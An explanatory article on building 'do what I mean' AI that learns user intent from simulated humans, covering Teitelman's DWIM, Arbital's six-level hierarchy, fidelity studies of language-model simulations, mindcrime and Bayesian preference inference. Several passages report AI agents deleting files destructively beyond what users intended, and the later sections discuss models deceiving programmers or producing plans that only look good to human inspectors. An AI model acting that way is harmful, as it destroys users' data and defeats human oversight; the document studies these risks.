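# Learning What Users Mean from Simulated Humans

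## What a "do what I mean" AI is, and how simulated humans would teach one

A "do what I mean" (DWIM) AI uses a model of what its user wants or believes to carry out what the user meant, not just what they literally said. The phrase comes from programming tools of around 1970. AI safety researchers later applied it to a harder version of the problem, in which the system is capable enough to cause serious damage by following an instruction to the letter. One proposal is for a DWIM AI to learn from simulated humans, which are computed stand-ins for people's judgements or behaviour, anything from an emulated brain to a language model playing a role. Developers would collect the preferences of these stand-ins, and the AI would generalise from that sample to what its real users mean.

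An office worker tells her assistant to "clear out the old project files". The backups and legal records are also old project files, but she doesn't say to keep them because it doesn't occur to her that anyone would delete them. *Intent* means what a user wants from a request, including unstated conditions like these. It is narrower than everything she values, most of which has no bearing on tidying a folder, but it still takes some working out. "Old" could mean untouched for a year or left over from a finished project, and "clear out" could mean delete or move to an archive.

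AI agents now do such jobs on real disks. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, quotes OpenAI's June 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI observed the model "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In OpenAI's internal simulations, the model's rate of destructive behaviour was 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are small, but the assumption behind them is wrong for the project files, since nobody had prohibited deleting legal records.

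Some of these accidents come from factual mistakes rather than a failure to grasp intent. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Landymore reports on a developer who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to do this and lost 15 years of family photographs, until he recovered them from an online backup. By the AI's own account, its script had run a delete command on a folder that it wrongly took to be empty. A better model of the user would have helped only indirectly, by prompting the AI to double-check anything he could not bear to lose.

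### The first DWIM

Warren Teitelman wrote the original DWIM for BBN-LISP, a version of the programming language Lisp that he helped develop at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Sources differ slightly on the date. Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) dates DWIM's introduction to 1968, while Teitelman's *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant* (1977) dates the start of the work to 1969. His retrospective *History of Interlisp* (2008) gives 1970 and describes the night he had the idea, at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He realised that "any competent Lisp programmer watching over my shoulder" would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for, and wondered why the computer couldn't.

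So he changed how Lisp handled names it did not recognize. Instead of stopping with an error, it now called a routine that searched a list of names suited to the context and scored each by how closely it matched what the user had typed, allowing for common typing mistakes such as doubled or transposed letters. Teitelman (1972) gave examples in *Automated programmering*. When a user typed DEFIN, DWIM changed it to DEFINE, printed a notice and carried on. When the mistake was in a stored program, DWIM proposed a correction and waited for approval, but went ahead if the user did not answer in time. The user could undo any correction. An assistant that is unsure what its user meant has much the same options today.

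According to the Interlisp manual's chapter *Automatic Error Correction*, the facility was meant to correct errors that another Lisp programmer could fix without knowing the program's purpose. The request about the project files falls outside that category because it contains no typo, and only someone who knows what the files are for could correct it.

A story in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, shows what can happen when such a system guesses wrong. According to the entry *DWIM*, Teitelman had added the feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto. A colleague typed a command to delete every file whose name ended in a dollar sign, which was how the local editor marked backups. There were no such files, so DWIM changed the command to one that deleted everything, displayed a message saying so, and began running it. He stopped the machine after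 losing half a dozen or so files. The two commands differ by only one character, but what he wanted was very different from what DWIM did. The story is hacker folklore and may have been embellished, but the mechanism is the one Teitelman described.

He knew that correcting spelling was only a start. At the end of the 1972 paper, he wrote that he hoped to represent the intent behind a request, so that the user could be less specific and the assistant could take more initiative.

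### Six levels of understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later worked out possible degrees of such understanding, which Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* presents as six levels. They apply to a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out particular tasks people give it. The running example is an order to cure a patient's cancer.

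At the lowest level, the system doesn't understand human intentions at all. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and people have to notice and veto it. The office worker would have to read the entire deletion list herself.

At the next level, *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike*, the system has a general notion of what people consider important. Its first surgical plan therefore already seals off the cut blood vessels, and its first plan for the project files keeps anything that looks like a legal record. People still check the plan, but they need fewer rounds of questions to reach a good one.

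*Do What You Know I Understood* adds a model of what people believe. The system compares what the user expects to happen with what the system expects, and reports the difference. If the office worker thinks the folder holds only drafts but it also holds signed contracts, the system tells her about the contracts before deleting anything.

A system at the *Do What I Know I Mean* (DWIKIM) level has an explicit psychological model of human preference and can predict users' behavior in a way that helps show what they want. It could work out from a large body of online writing that someone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patient healthy for the patient's sake. It could also guess that a request to clear out files, typed a minute after a "disk full" warning, is meant to free up space, and start with the large duplicates.

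In *Do What I Don't Know I Mean* (DWIDKIM), the system notices a fact that the user hasn't considered and that would change her decision, such as a law requiring her firm to keep invoices for several more years. Arbital advises that the system should normally warn the user at this point rather than act on what it thinks she would have said. The highest level is *extrapolated volition*, in which the system does what the user, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as smart as the system.

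The simulated-human proposal aims at DWIKIM. A record of what simulated people choose in thousands of situations is well suited to building a predictive model of users. Simulated people can also report what they expect to happen, which helps with the level below DWIKIM, and the resulting model might support DWIDKIM-style warnings. Extrapolated volition is much more ambitious than understanding the intent behind a request.

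Higher levels in this scheme also have drawbacks. A DWIM system that originates plans, some of which nobody fully supervises, has a very complicated goal, and Arbital considers it harder to train and more likely to break than one that only flags suspicious plans from another source. Users may also become complacent about checking. Accurate psychological models would make it easier for a system to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong, and sufficiently detailed models might be minds whose treatment matters morally. These last two concerns are more serious than usual here because the proposal begins by building accurate models of people.

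### The proposal in four steps

Each step uses the previous step's output. *Verification* means using testing, inspection or proof to justify trusting the result in situations not yet seen, and its purpose differs at each step.

| Step | Input | Output | What verification has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate people | Data about real people | Simulated humans | That they answer and act as the real people would |
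| Sample their preferences | Simulated humans and a set of situations | A finite record of choices, ratings or corrections | That the situations resemble those of real use, and that the answers express what the person wants |
| Infer an intent model | The record | A general model of what users mean | That the model is right beyond the sample |
| Act on it | A real request, its context and the intent model | An action, a question or a refusal | That the model really governs the AI's choices, and that the AI does not exploit the model's mistakes |

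For the project files, developers might have a language model play accountants and project managers, show each of them a folder and a request, and record what they would keep. The *learning step* then uses this sample to infer an *intent model*, the AI's internal account of what its users mean. When the office worker types her request, the assistant uses the intent model to decide what to do. It deletes the drafts, leaves the backups alone, and perhaps asks about a folder it cannot classify.

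Errors in the simulation carry over into the intent model. If the simulated accountants care less about legal records than real ones do, the data will reflect that indifference and the intent model will generalise it. The learning step can also go wrong on flawless data. Suppose that in every sampled folder the legal records sat in a subfolder named "Legal". One intent model might protect legal records, while another protects whatever is in a subfolder of that name. The two agree on the whole sample but differ on a signed contract that somebody left among the drafts. The developers can't determine which model they have by counting correct answers within the sample.

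### Why simulate people who could be asked

The assistant should sometimes ask its user what she means, but every question takes some of the effort she wanted to save, and she will not answer one for each of forty thousand files. Developers can also question large numbers of real people in advance, and simulated humans would replace or add to those people's answers.

Simulated people are useful largely because real people would take too long to judge every case. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a file affect whether to delete it, such as whether it is a duplicate or whether a colleague opened it last week. That makes 1,024 kinds of file. With five wordings of the request and twenty types of user, there are 102,400 cases, and at thirty seconds each, a person would need about 850 hours to judge each one once. Simulated people need computing time instead, and developers can run thousands of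 them side by side. Developers can also return a simulated person to an earlier state and ask the same question with one word changed. A real person would remember the first question, which would spoil the comparison.

Researchers also can't stage some situations. They would have to destroy the only copy of a firm's records to watch how the firm reacts when a court demands them, and they would need an assistant far more capable than any in existence to learn what people would want from it. Real people can answer hypothetical questions about such cases, but researchers can't observe them living through one.

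All these advantages depend on *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulated human's answers and actions match those of the people it represents. A larger sample averages out random error but doesn't reduce a shared bias, so a million answers from simulated accountants who all make the same mistake are no better than a hundred. Simulation is most attractive for situations too dangerous or too hypothetical to stage, but in those situations there are no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones.

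### Reward functions and distribution shift

Several of the difficulties came up on 27 October 2013, years before language models could simulate an accountant, when MIRI met with three members of the effective altruism community to discuss its strategy. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, took part for MIRI. The other three were Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had called the meeting; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded Anthropic. They disagreed about whether good behaviour in trials is a reason for trust, whether a system that predicts people well would have a concept of what they want, and how easily people could inspect such a system's internal state. These are separate arguments that bear on different steps of the proposal. MIRI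 edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its wording is not always the speakers' own.

One of Steinhardt's examples concerned a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how much someone wants it. In the transcript that MIRI released, he describes programs that watch an expert drive and infer which goals would make a person drive like that. The programmers choose the form of the rule beforehand. In the simplest version it is a weighted sum:

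reward = w₁ × smooth road + w₂ × bumpy road + w₃ × slippery road + w₄ × off the road

The program looks for weights under which the expert's driving scores well, and should end up with a high w₁ and a very low w₄. Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers had sorted the road into types themselves. They had, and Steinhardt did not claim the method came close to solving the general problem. Similarly, if the rule for the files can refer only to a file's age, size and format, no choice of weights will protect legal records as such.

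A good reward function also determines when the AI should ask. Suppose the reward is 1 for deleting an unwanted draft, −1,000 for losing a legal record and −0.1 for interrupting the user. If a file has a 1% chance of being a legal record, deleting it without asking has an expected reward of 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. Asking first, and deleting only if it is a draft, gives 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89. With these invented numbers, deleting without asking has the higher expected reward only when the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

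*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an AI was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Yudkowsky, who spoke of "context changes", argued that if a system has worked 10,000 times in simulation, its first run in the real world is not another draw from the same distribution. He accepted statistical guarantees for a barrel whose contents are independent and identically distributed: after 1,000 successful draws, he would trust the next one to fail with a probability below 1 in 1,000. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, gives 1 in 1,002.) But he doubted that the guarantee would extend to a different barrel.

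Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, and that a system that could not cope with change would not last long enough to become powerful. That is a fair answer for failures that show up in daily use, but a weaker one for rare failures, such as a lost contract that nobody looks for until there is a lawsuit.

Teitelman's DWIM is a small example of the problem. He reported in 1972 that it almost never made a wrong correction, but according to the Jargon File, it wrongly corrected the typos of anyone who typed differently from him. Both may be true if he had fitted it to his own typing mistakes. An AI taught by simulated humans would face two such shifts at once, one from the sampled folders to the user's own folder and one from the simulated people to the user. Developers can narrow the first by sampling folders more widely, but that doesn't narrow the second, which depends on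 how faithful a simulated human can be.

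## Building the simulated humans

Simulated humans differ mainly in how much of a person they copy. A whole-brain emulation would copy the brain. An imitation-learned policy copies recorded behaviour, and a persona-prompted language model starts from a description of someone and fills in the rest. Nobody has built a whole-brain emulation of a human, and most of the evidence on how closely simulations match people concerns language models.

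### Whole-brain emulation

A *whole-brain emulation* would be a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Its builders would start from a scan of the brain's cells and connections, plus measurements of how those cells work. The simulated brain activity could then control a voice or a pair of simulated hands. Developers could emulate an accountant, give her the folder of old project files, and see what she deleted.

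Researchers have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, compared with around 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation needs more than a wiring map, which leaves out much of how each connection behaves and how experience changes it. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but simulations still don't reproduce everything the worm does.

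### Imitating recorded behaviour

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a person might take next, based on everything they have seen and done so far. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* sketches how to learn one. Developers would put a group of willing people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other files, and record what they type. Each keystroke is an action, and whatever appears between keystrokes is an observation. A learning algorithm would pick the policy that best explains the record, and the developers would freeze it once they were satisfied. They could then run many copies, each much faster than a person.

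Commenters raised several objections. Imitating people accurately enough to be safe is hard and takes a great deal of data about them, so developers might well build a dangerous AI of another kind first. A learning algorithm might also learn to plan before it learns human goals and human caution. The post's author answered that the record would rule out any dangerous planner, since the people in the house never did anything of the kind. That is a good answer for an ideal statistician who weighs every hypothesis against all the data, but the commenter had in mind neural networks, which may learn planning all at once and the human restrictions on it only later. Even a perfect copy would still behave badly under extreme conditions in the ways that people do.

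The closest existing system is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024) and published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary language, with over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and kept its original weights fixed. They added new weights, equal to 0.15% of the total, and trained only these to predict what participants chose.

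In the main test, Binz and colleagues evaluated Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training. When the average log-likelihoods are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for unmodified Llama. It also kept its lead when the researchers changed a familiar task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option gambling task.

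These scores measure prediction one step at a time, with the participant's real earlier choices in view. Producing a whole session is harder. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a game of two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, that swap odds halfway through. A model that just repeats the player's last choice will predict most moves correctly, but when it plays alone it never switches machines. Centaur playing alone switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the machine that had stopped paying. Unmodified Llama was the worse predictor and the better player. (The comparison data for this game came from a standard learning model, not from people.)

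On another gambling task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect in Centaur, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration from it on the same task. This disagreement matters because the proposal needs simulated people who can act without a real person's history. If developers already had the accountant's own choices for a folder, they would hardly need to simulate her.

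Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, instead replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, using the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. Centaur should then have predicted only J, but it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It did worse than with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent. But Liu and Ding suspect that much of its success comes from statistical patterns in the answers, which would make Centaur a poor simulated user for learning what instructions mean.

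Other critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind at all. According to Science (2025), they pointed to its recall of implausibly long strings of digits and its superhuman reaction times, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That objection matters less here, because a model that behaves like a human would be enough for collecting preferences, even if its internal workings are opaque. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says the output of such models is often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but also that the models must be continually calibrated against fresh human data.

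### Personas and interview transcripts

The cheapest way to simulate a human is to give a language model a description of someone and instruct it to answer as that person would. The description can be a line of demographics, a set of past survey answers or a long interview. The model returns text, such as a choice, a rating or an explanation. Such simulations are already in use, and companies sell them.

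*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested the interview version. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each full transcript into a language model's prompt to simulate that participant. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. The participants repeated all of this two weeks later.

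That second round gives the score its yardstick. People change their answers, so no simulation can be expected to match every one. Park and colleagues divided the simulations' accuracy by the participants' accuracy at repeating themselves:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The simulations therefore got nearly a third of the answers wrong, despite their headline normalised score of 0.85. Random guessing would match 27.03% of answers, a normalised score of about 0.33. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added about 0.14.

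A simulation can also score above 1. Suppose a woman wavers on a question and says yes 70% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation that always says yes will agree with her 70% of the time and score 1.21 (0.7 / 0.58), even though it doesn't capture her wavering.

*Digital twins* are simulations of specific people. The best-known public ones come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 of these people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics, 0.734 for simulations given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. Correlations between people's answers and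 their twins' answers within each outcome averaged only 0.20, so a twin gave little indication of whether its human would answer above or below the average.

### What the average answer hides

Two groups of researchers had thus studied the same twins and come to very different verdicts, since Toubia and colleagues had reported accuracy at 88% of people's own consistency. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, trace the conflict to the scoring. They tried a predictor that ignores the person entirely and gives everyone the average answer to the question. It reached 92.6% of people's own consistency on the twins' original test, where they put the language model at 89.0%. It also won on three other datasets:

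| Dataset | Language model's accuracy (0–100) | Average answer's accuracy (0–100) | Share of variation around the average that the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Toubia and colleagues' survey | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| 40 held-out social science studies | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

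The average came from other people's answers to the same question, which the language models had not seen, so it cannot replace a simulation when nobody has answered the question yet. But it shows that a simulation can score well without any information about the individual.

Ahn and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in people's answers was stable enough to predict, using data from roughly 2,000 people who had answered the same 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 38.8% was noise that changed between the two occasions. Another 6.4% came from steady habits, such as rating everything highly. The remaining 54.8% was each person's steady reaction to particular questions. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

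This is the part the assistant most needs for the project files. Any competent model can guess that most people want to keep signed contracts. If the office worker also wants to keep the drafts of one failed bid because she plans to reuse them, the assistant can't infer that from an average, and probably can't infer it from her age and job title either. She may have to tell the assistant, or it may have to learn from how she treated similar files before.

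The best results of 2026 are more encouraging. Park and colleagues have revised their paper, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and rerun the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers matched their own human on 73% of GSS answers and a generic simulation of no particular person on 64%. Simulations given only demographics matched their human on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. When asked again, the people matched their own answers 80% of the time.

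Rich descriptions can therefore make a simulation resemble a particular person, at least on this survey. Part of the gain is more like looking up answers than understanding the person. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten GSS questions and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues tested older models, none newer than Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

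### Known distortions

Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In the revised Park study, simulations built from demographic descriptions gave answers with 70% of the human spread, and those built from interviews and surveys together reached 87%. This is a problem for an assistant that deletes files. If one user in fifty keeps every draft and the simulated sample contains nobody like that, the intent model will treat deleting drafts as safe for everyone.

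The way developers train language models contributes to this. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets and asked 45 models to predict how groups of people would split over multiple-choice questions. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split between the options scores 0. If 70% of people would choose yes, an even split is 20 percentage points off. A model that predicts 62% is 8 points off, so it would score 60 (the benchmark itself divides by the even split's average error over each dataset). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. It is now an old model, and scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better.

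Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improves predictions where people largely agree and worsens them where people are divided. Training on human answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues calculate that the model became worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

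Stereotyping is a related fault. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins built only from demographics (an average distance of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252). Twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. In SimBench, models did worst on groups defined by religion or ideology.

Richer descriptions help some groups more than others. In the revised Park study, combining interviews with surveys narrowed the accuracy gaps between education groups and between income groups until they were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups answered. But the gap by religious attendance grew. In the 2024 version, interviews reduced the gap between racial groups, but in the revision, interviews alone widened it by 1.8 percentage points.

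Simulated people also overreact to wording. In the five experiments, researchers gave different groups different versions of a text and measured how far apart their answers were. The simulated effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the human ones with demographic descriptions, and 4.9 times with interviews and surveys. Some of this exaggeration comes from the simulated people's lack of variety, because the measure divides the difference between groups by the spread within them. The exaggeration still spoils comparisons in which developers replay a situation with one word of the request changed. Simulated users may treat "clear out" and "tidy up" as very different orders when real users would hardly notice the change. The prompt that creates the simulated person matters too. Across versions of the Twin-2K-500 prompt, output format, settings and model, the share of individual variation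 explained ranged from 3.87% to 6.21%.

Results are weakest on questions unlike the training data. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its makers had trained on 170 social science studies and tested on 40 others. It explained 7.57% of individual variation on the training studies but only 0.73% on the new ones, less than the 1.77% explained by an untrained comparison model. Peng and colleagues found a similar drop with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data.

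*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that tests on existing data cannot show that twins will work for new topics or future interventions. On simulating long stretches of activity, *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites a finding that simulated records of people's digital activity drift towards an unusually positive "average person".

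### From survey answers to a folder of files

A simulation that scores well on surveys captures a fair amount of what people say they think. Developers could use it to find out which requests are contentious or what most people would object to, but its precision is limited even for these purposes. The twins' average answer to a question was off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues liken this to the error from asking only ten real people, though running more twins would not reduce it.

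Survey fidelity is much weaker evidence about intent in a practical task. A survey question lists the possible answers, but nothing in the request to clear out old files indicates that some might need protecting. The simulated worker must notice or overlook the legal records as a real worker would. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions where the people they simulated made mistakes. A simulated office worker with perfect knowledge of record-keeping law would write a request that excluded the legal records, so the assistant would never learn to handle the careless requests that real people type.

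The economic games measure behavior more directly than the surveys do, because the human participants played for real money. Rich descriptions stopped helping in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the revised study's simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Simulations given interviews or survey answers ranked people by generosity and trust slightly less accurately than simulations given only demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people understand themselves but not how they behave when incentives change. Comparing simulated users with real users of AI assistants is a more direct test, and errors in the simulated users limit what any test that relies on them can establish.

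### Whether a simulation can be harmed

More detailed simulations would probably have higher fidelity, but they also strengthen Arbital's concern that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a mind. Mistreating such a mind is called *mindcrime*. The argument assumes that the badness of suffering depends on the processes in a brain, not on the material that carries them out. On that assumption, if a simulation of a frightened accountant reproduces those processes, someone is actually frightened.

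A whole-brain emulation is the clearest candidate for having experiences, since it is meant to reproduce everything that matters to how the brain works. It is far less certain whether a language model playing an accountant has any, and the fidelity studies don't settle it. The question is more pressing because there could be so many runs. Developers who wanted a judgement on each of the 102,400 file-deletion cases might start a simulated person afresh for every one. Many runs could also be distressing, since simulations would replace trials too harmful to run with real people.

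One reply is that coarser models may suffice. Developers may be able to predict what accountants keep without simulating an accountant's inner life. An extreme example is the average-answer predictor, which is just one number per question and cannot be mistreated. It still beat the language models on all four of Ahn and colleagues' datasets.

A coarse model loses what made simulation attractive. An average doesn't show how a particular user differs from others, and there is no average for a question nobody has answered. To predict someone's reaction to a situation unlike any in the data, a model may have to work through something like that person's own reasoning. Nobody knows how much of that reasoning a program can reproduce before it becomes a being with interests. Developers could use coarse models for routine files and ask real people about the rest, but then they wouldn't be using simulation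 where it would be most useful.

### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that the field should put more effort into AI designs that contain no models of humans, partly because of mindcrime. Like the commenters on imitation, they also worried that a system built to predict goal-directed people might contain goal-directed processes of its own.

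Their argument most relevant to a DWIM AI is that human approval stops being an independent check on an AI's work if the AI has a model of what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a city, and people inspect the plans before building anything. If the AI knows nothing about human psychology and the plans look good, they are most likely good. An AI that models human approval could arrive at plans that merely look good to inspectors, because it has in effect already used their approval in making the design. The office worker who looks over a proposed deletion list is in the same position if the assistant has a detailed model of which lists she accepts.

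Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models is difficult. Many useful tasks are about people, and even a transit problem contains information about the passengers. An AI that knows nothing about people also needs a far more complete specification, since it can't fill in what its users left out. For a DWIM AI this objection is close to decisive, because only the lowest of Arbital's six levels requires no understanding of human intentions. Language models learn from human writing, so a developer who strictly avoided human models would also have to give up most of present-day AI.

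The argument about checking still applies to an AI that models people, so developers have a reason to keep some evidence out of the simulation, such as the judgements of real accountants whose answers were never in the training data. Even those accountants might approve a list that only looks right, because they share the blind spots of the people the AI learned from. A record of which deleted files users later tried to recover would be more independent evidence, but it would come too late for anyone without a backup.

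## Inferring preferences from simulated choices

Even a perfect simulation of an accountant only keeps some files and deletes others. The learning step has to work backwards from a record of such choices to what the person wanted. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule. Developers list some hypotheses about what the user wants, give each a prior probability, and update on the record:

posterior probability of a hypothesis ∝ prior probability × probability of the observed choices under that hypothesis

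The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two hypotheses about a user who is clearing out old files. Under the *safekeeping* hypothesis, she wants to be able to restore anything she deletes, and she keeps any given backup with probability 0.9. Under the *space* hypothesis, she mainly wants room on the disk, and she keeps a backup with probability 0.6. The developers start at 50% each and watch her keep three backups:

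safekeeping: 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645

space: 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108

posterior for safekeeping = 0.3645 ÷ (0.3645 + 0.108) ≈ 77%

After ten kept backups, the posterior probability of safekeeping is 98%. Each kept backup multiplies the odds on safekeeping by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). A deleted backup would divide them by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1), offsetting the evidence from between three and four kept ones.

The calculation is easy once the developers have supplied its inputs, which include a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. In the 2013 meeting that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky illustrated this difficulty with the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The player jumps on one enemy, dodges another and eats a mushroom. A program with no knowledge of video games would have to form the concept of survival before it could guess that the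 player wanted to survive.

### Where the probabilities come from

The other ingredient is the pair of numbers 0.9 and 0.6. They come from a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's wants turn into choices. If developers assumed that people always choose what is best for them, a single slip would rule out the correct hypothesis for good. Most use a more forgiving assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

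probability of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost always picks the better one. With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on β and the difference in value between them. If β is 1 and keeping a backup is worth 2.2 more to her than deleting it, she keeps it with probability 0.9. If it is worth only 0.4 more, the probability is 0.6. So the two hypotheses are claims about how much she values a backup.

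*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies this reasoning to whole courses of action. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function. Steinhardt's driving programs, with their weights for different kinds of road, were an early example. In IRL, the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. Emptying the recycle bin is worse than moving a file into it, because the user loses the chance to change her mind.

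*Reward modelling* usually works from comparisons. A person picks the better of two cleaned-up folders, and the same formula applies with the two folders as the options. If the model scores them 2 and 0 (with β = 1), the person should pick the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Developers train a neural network to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies have used to tune their assistants. The network can respond to anything it detects in a folder, so nobody has to list the relevant features beforehand. But training normally yields only the best-fitting network, with no record of how well the alternatives fit, so an assistant built on it would treat the 77% above much like the 98%.

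### When the simulator supplies the answer

Now suppose the simulated user keeps backups with probability 0.9 whatever her goal is, perhaps because the language model simulating her was trained on a lot of advice about backing things up. A kept backup is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so confidence in safekeeping should stay at 50%. Developers who don't know about this quirk will keep using 0.6 for the space hypothesis, and after ten kept backups their confidence in safekeeping will still reach 98%.

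More simulated data makes this worse. In a typical run of 100 decisions, the simulated user keeps 90 backups and deletes 10. The developers' formula then gives odds of nearly seven billion to one in favour of safekeeping, entirely because of the quirk. The mistake here is at least on the cautious side. If a simulated user deleted drafts regardless of her goal, the intent model would assign equally high odds to a more dangerous conclusion.

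Developers can guard against this by allowing for it in advance. If they assign a 20% chance to the simulator ignoring the user's goal in this way, their confidence that the goal is safekeeping can't exceed 83% (1 ÷ 1.2), however many backups the simulated user keeps. To be more confident than that, they need a different kind of evidence.

Simulation allows a test that is hard to run with real people, because developers can assign the goal. They can instruct simulated users to care only about disk space, then count how many backups these users keep. If the users still keep 90%, the developers have found the quirk. If the figure falls to 60%, they know that the simulator responds to goals, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it responds as people do.

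### What more questions can settle

*Identifiability* is whether the data could distinguish one preference hypothesis from its rivals if there were enough of it. Sometimes the only obstacle is a poor choice of questions. An intent model that protects legal records and one that protects anything in a subfolder named "Legal" make different predictions about a contract left among the drafts. Developers can move a contract there, change nothing else, and ask the simulated user again. They can also search for the cases where the remaining hypotheses' predictions differ most and ask about those first.

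Some remaining ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every score, or doubling them all, leaves her preferences in the same order. Other ambiguity is harmless only until circumstances change. Suppose that on the simulated computer, deleting a file moves it to the recycle bin 99% of the time and destroys it 1% of the time. Her behaviour reveals how much she values pressing "delete", which is an average over the two outcomes. With invented numbers, these two reward functions give the same average:

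0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49) = 0.5

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5

Someone with the first reward function dreads losing a file, and someone with the second doesn't care where it goes. They behave identically on this computer, but on one with no recycle bin, deleting is worth −49 to the first person and 0.5 to the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the AI uses the learned reward function in the environment where it learned it. But if even one action has different consequences in a single situation in the new environment, reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can differ there as much as any two reward functions can. This is true however small the change is, because the hidden values can be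 arbitrarily extreme as long as they cancel out in the old environment.
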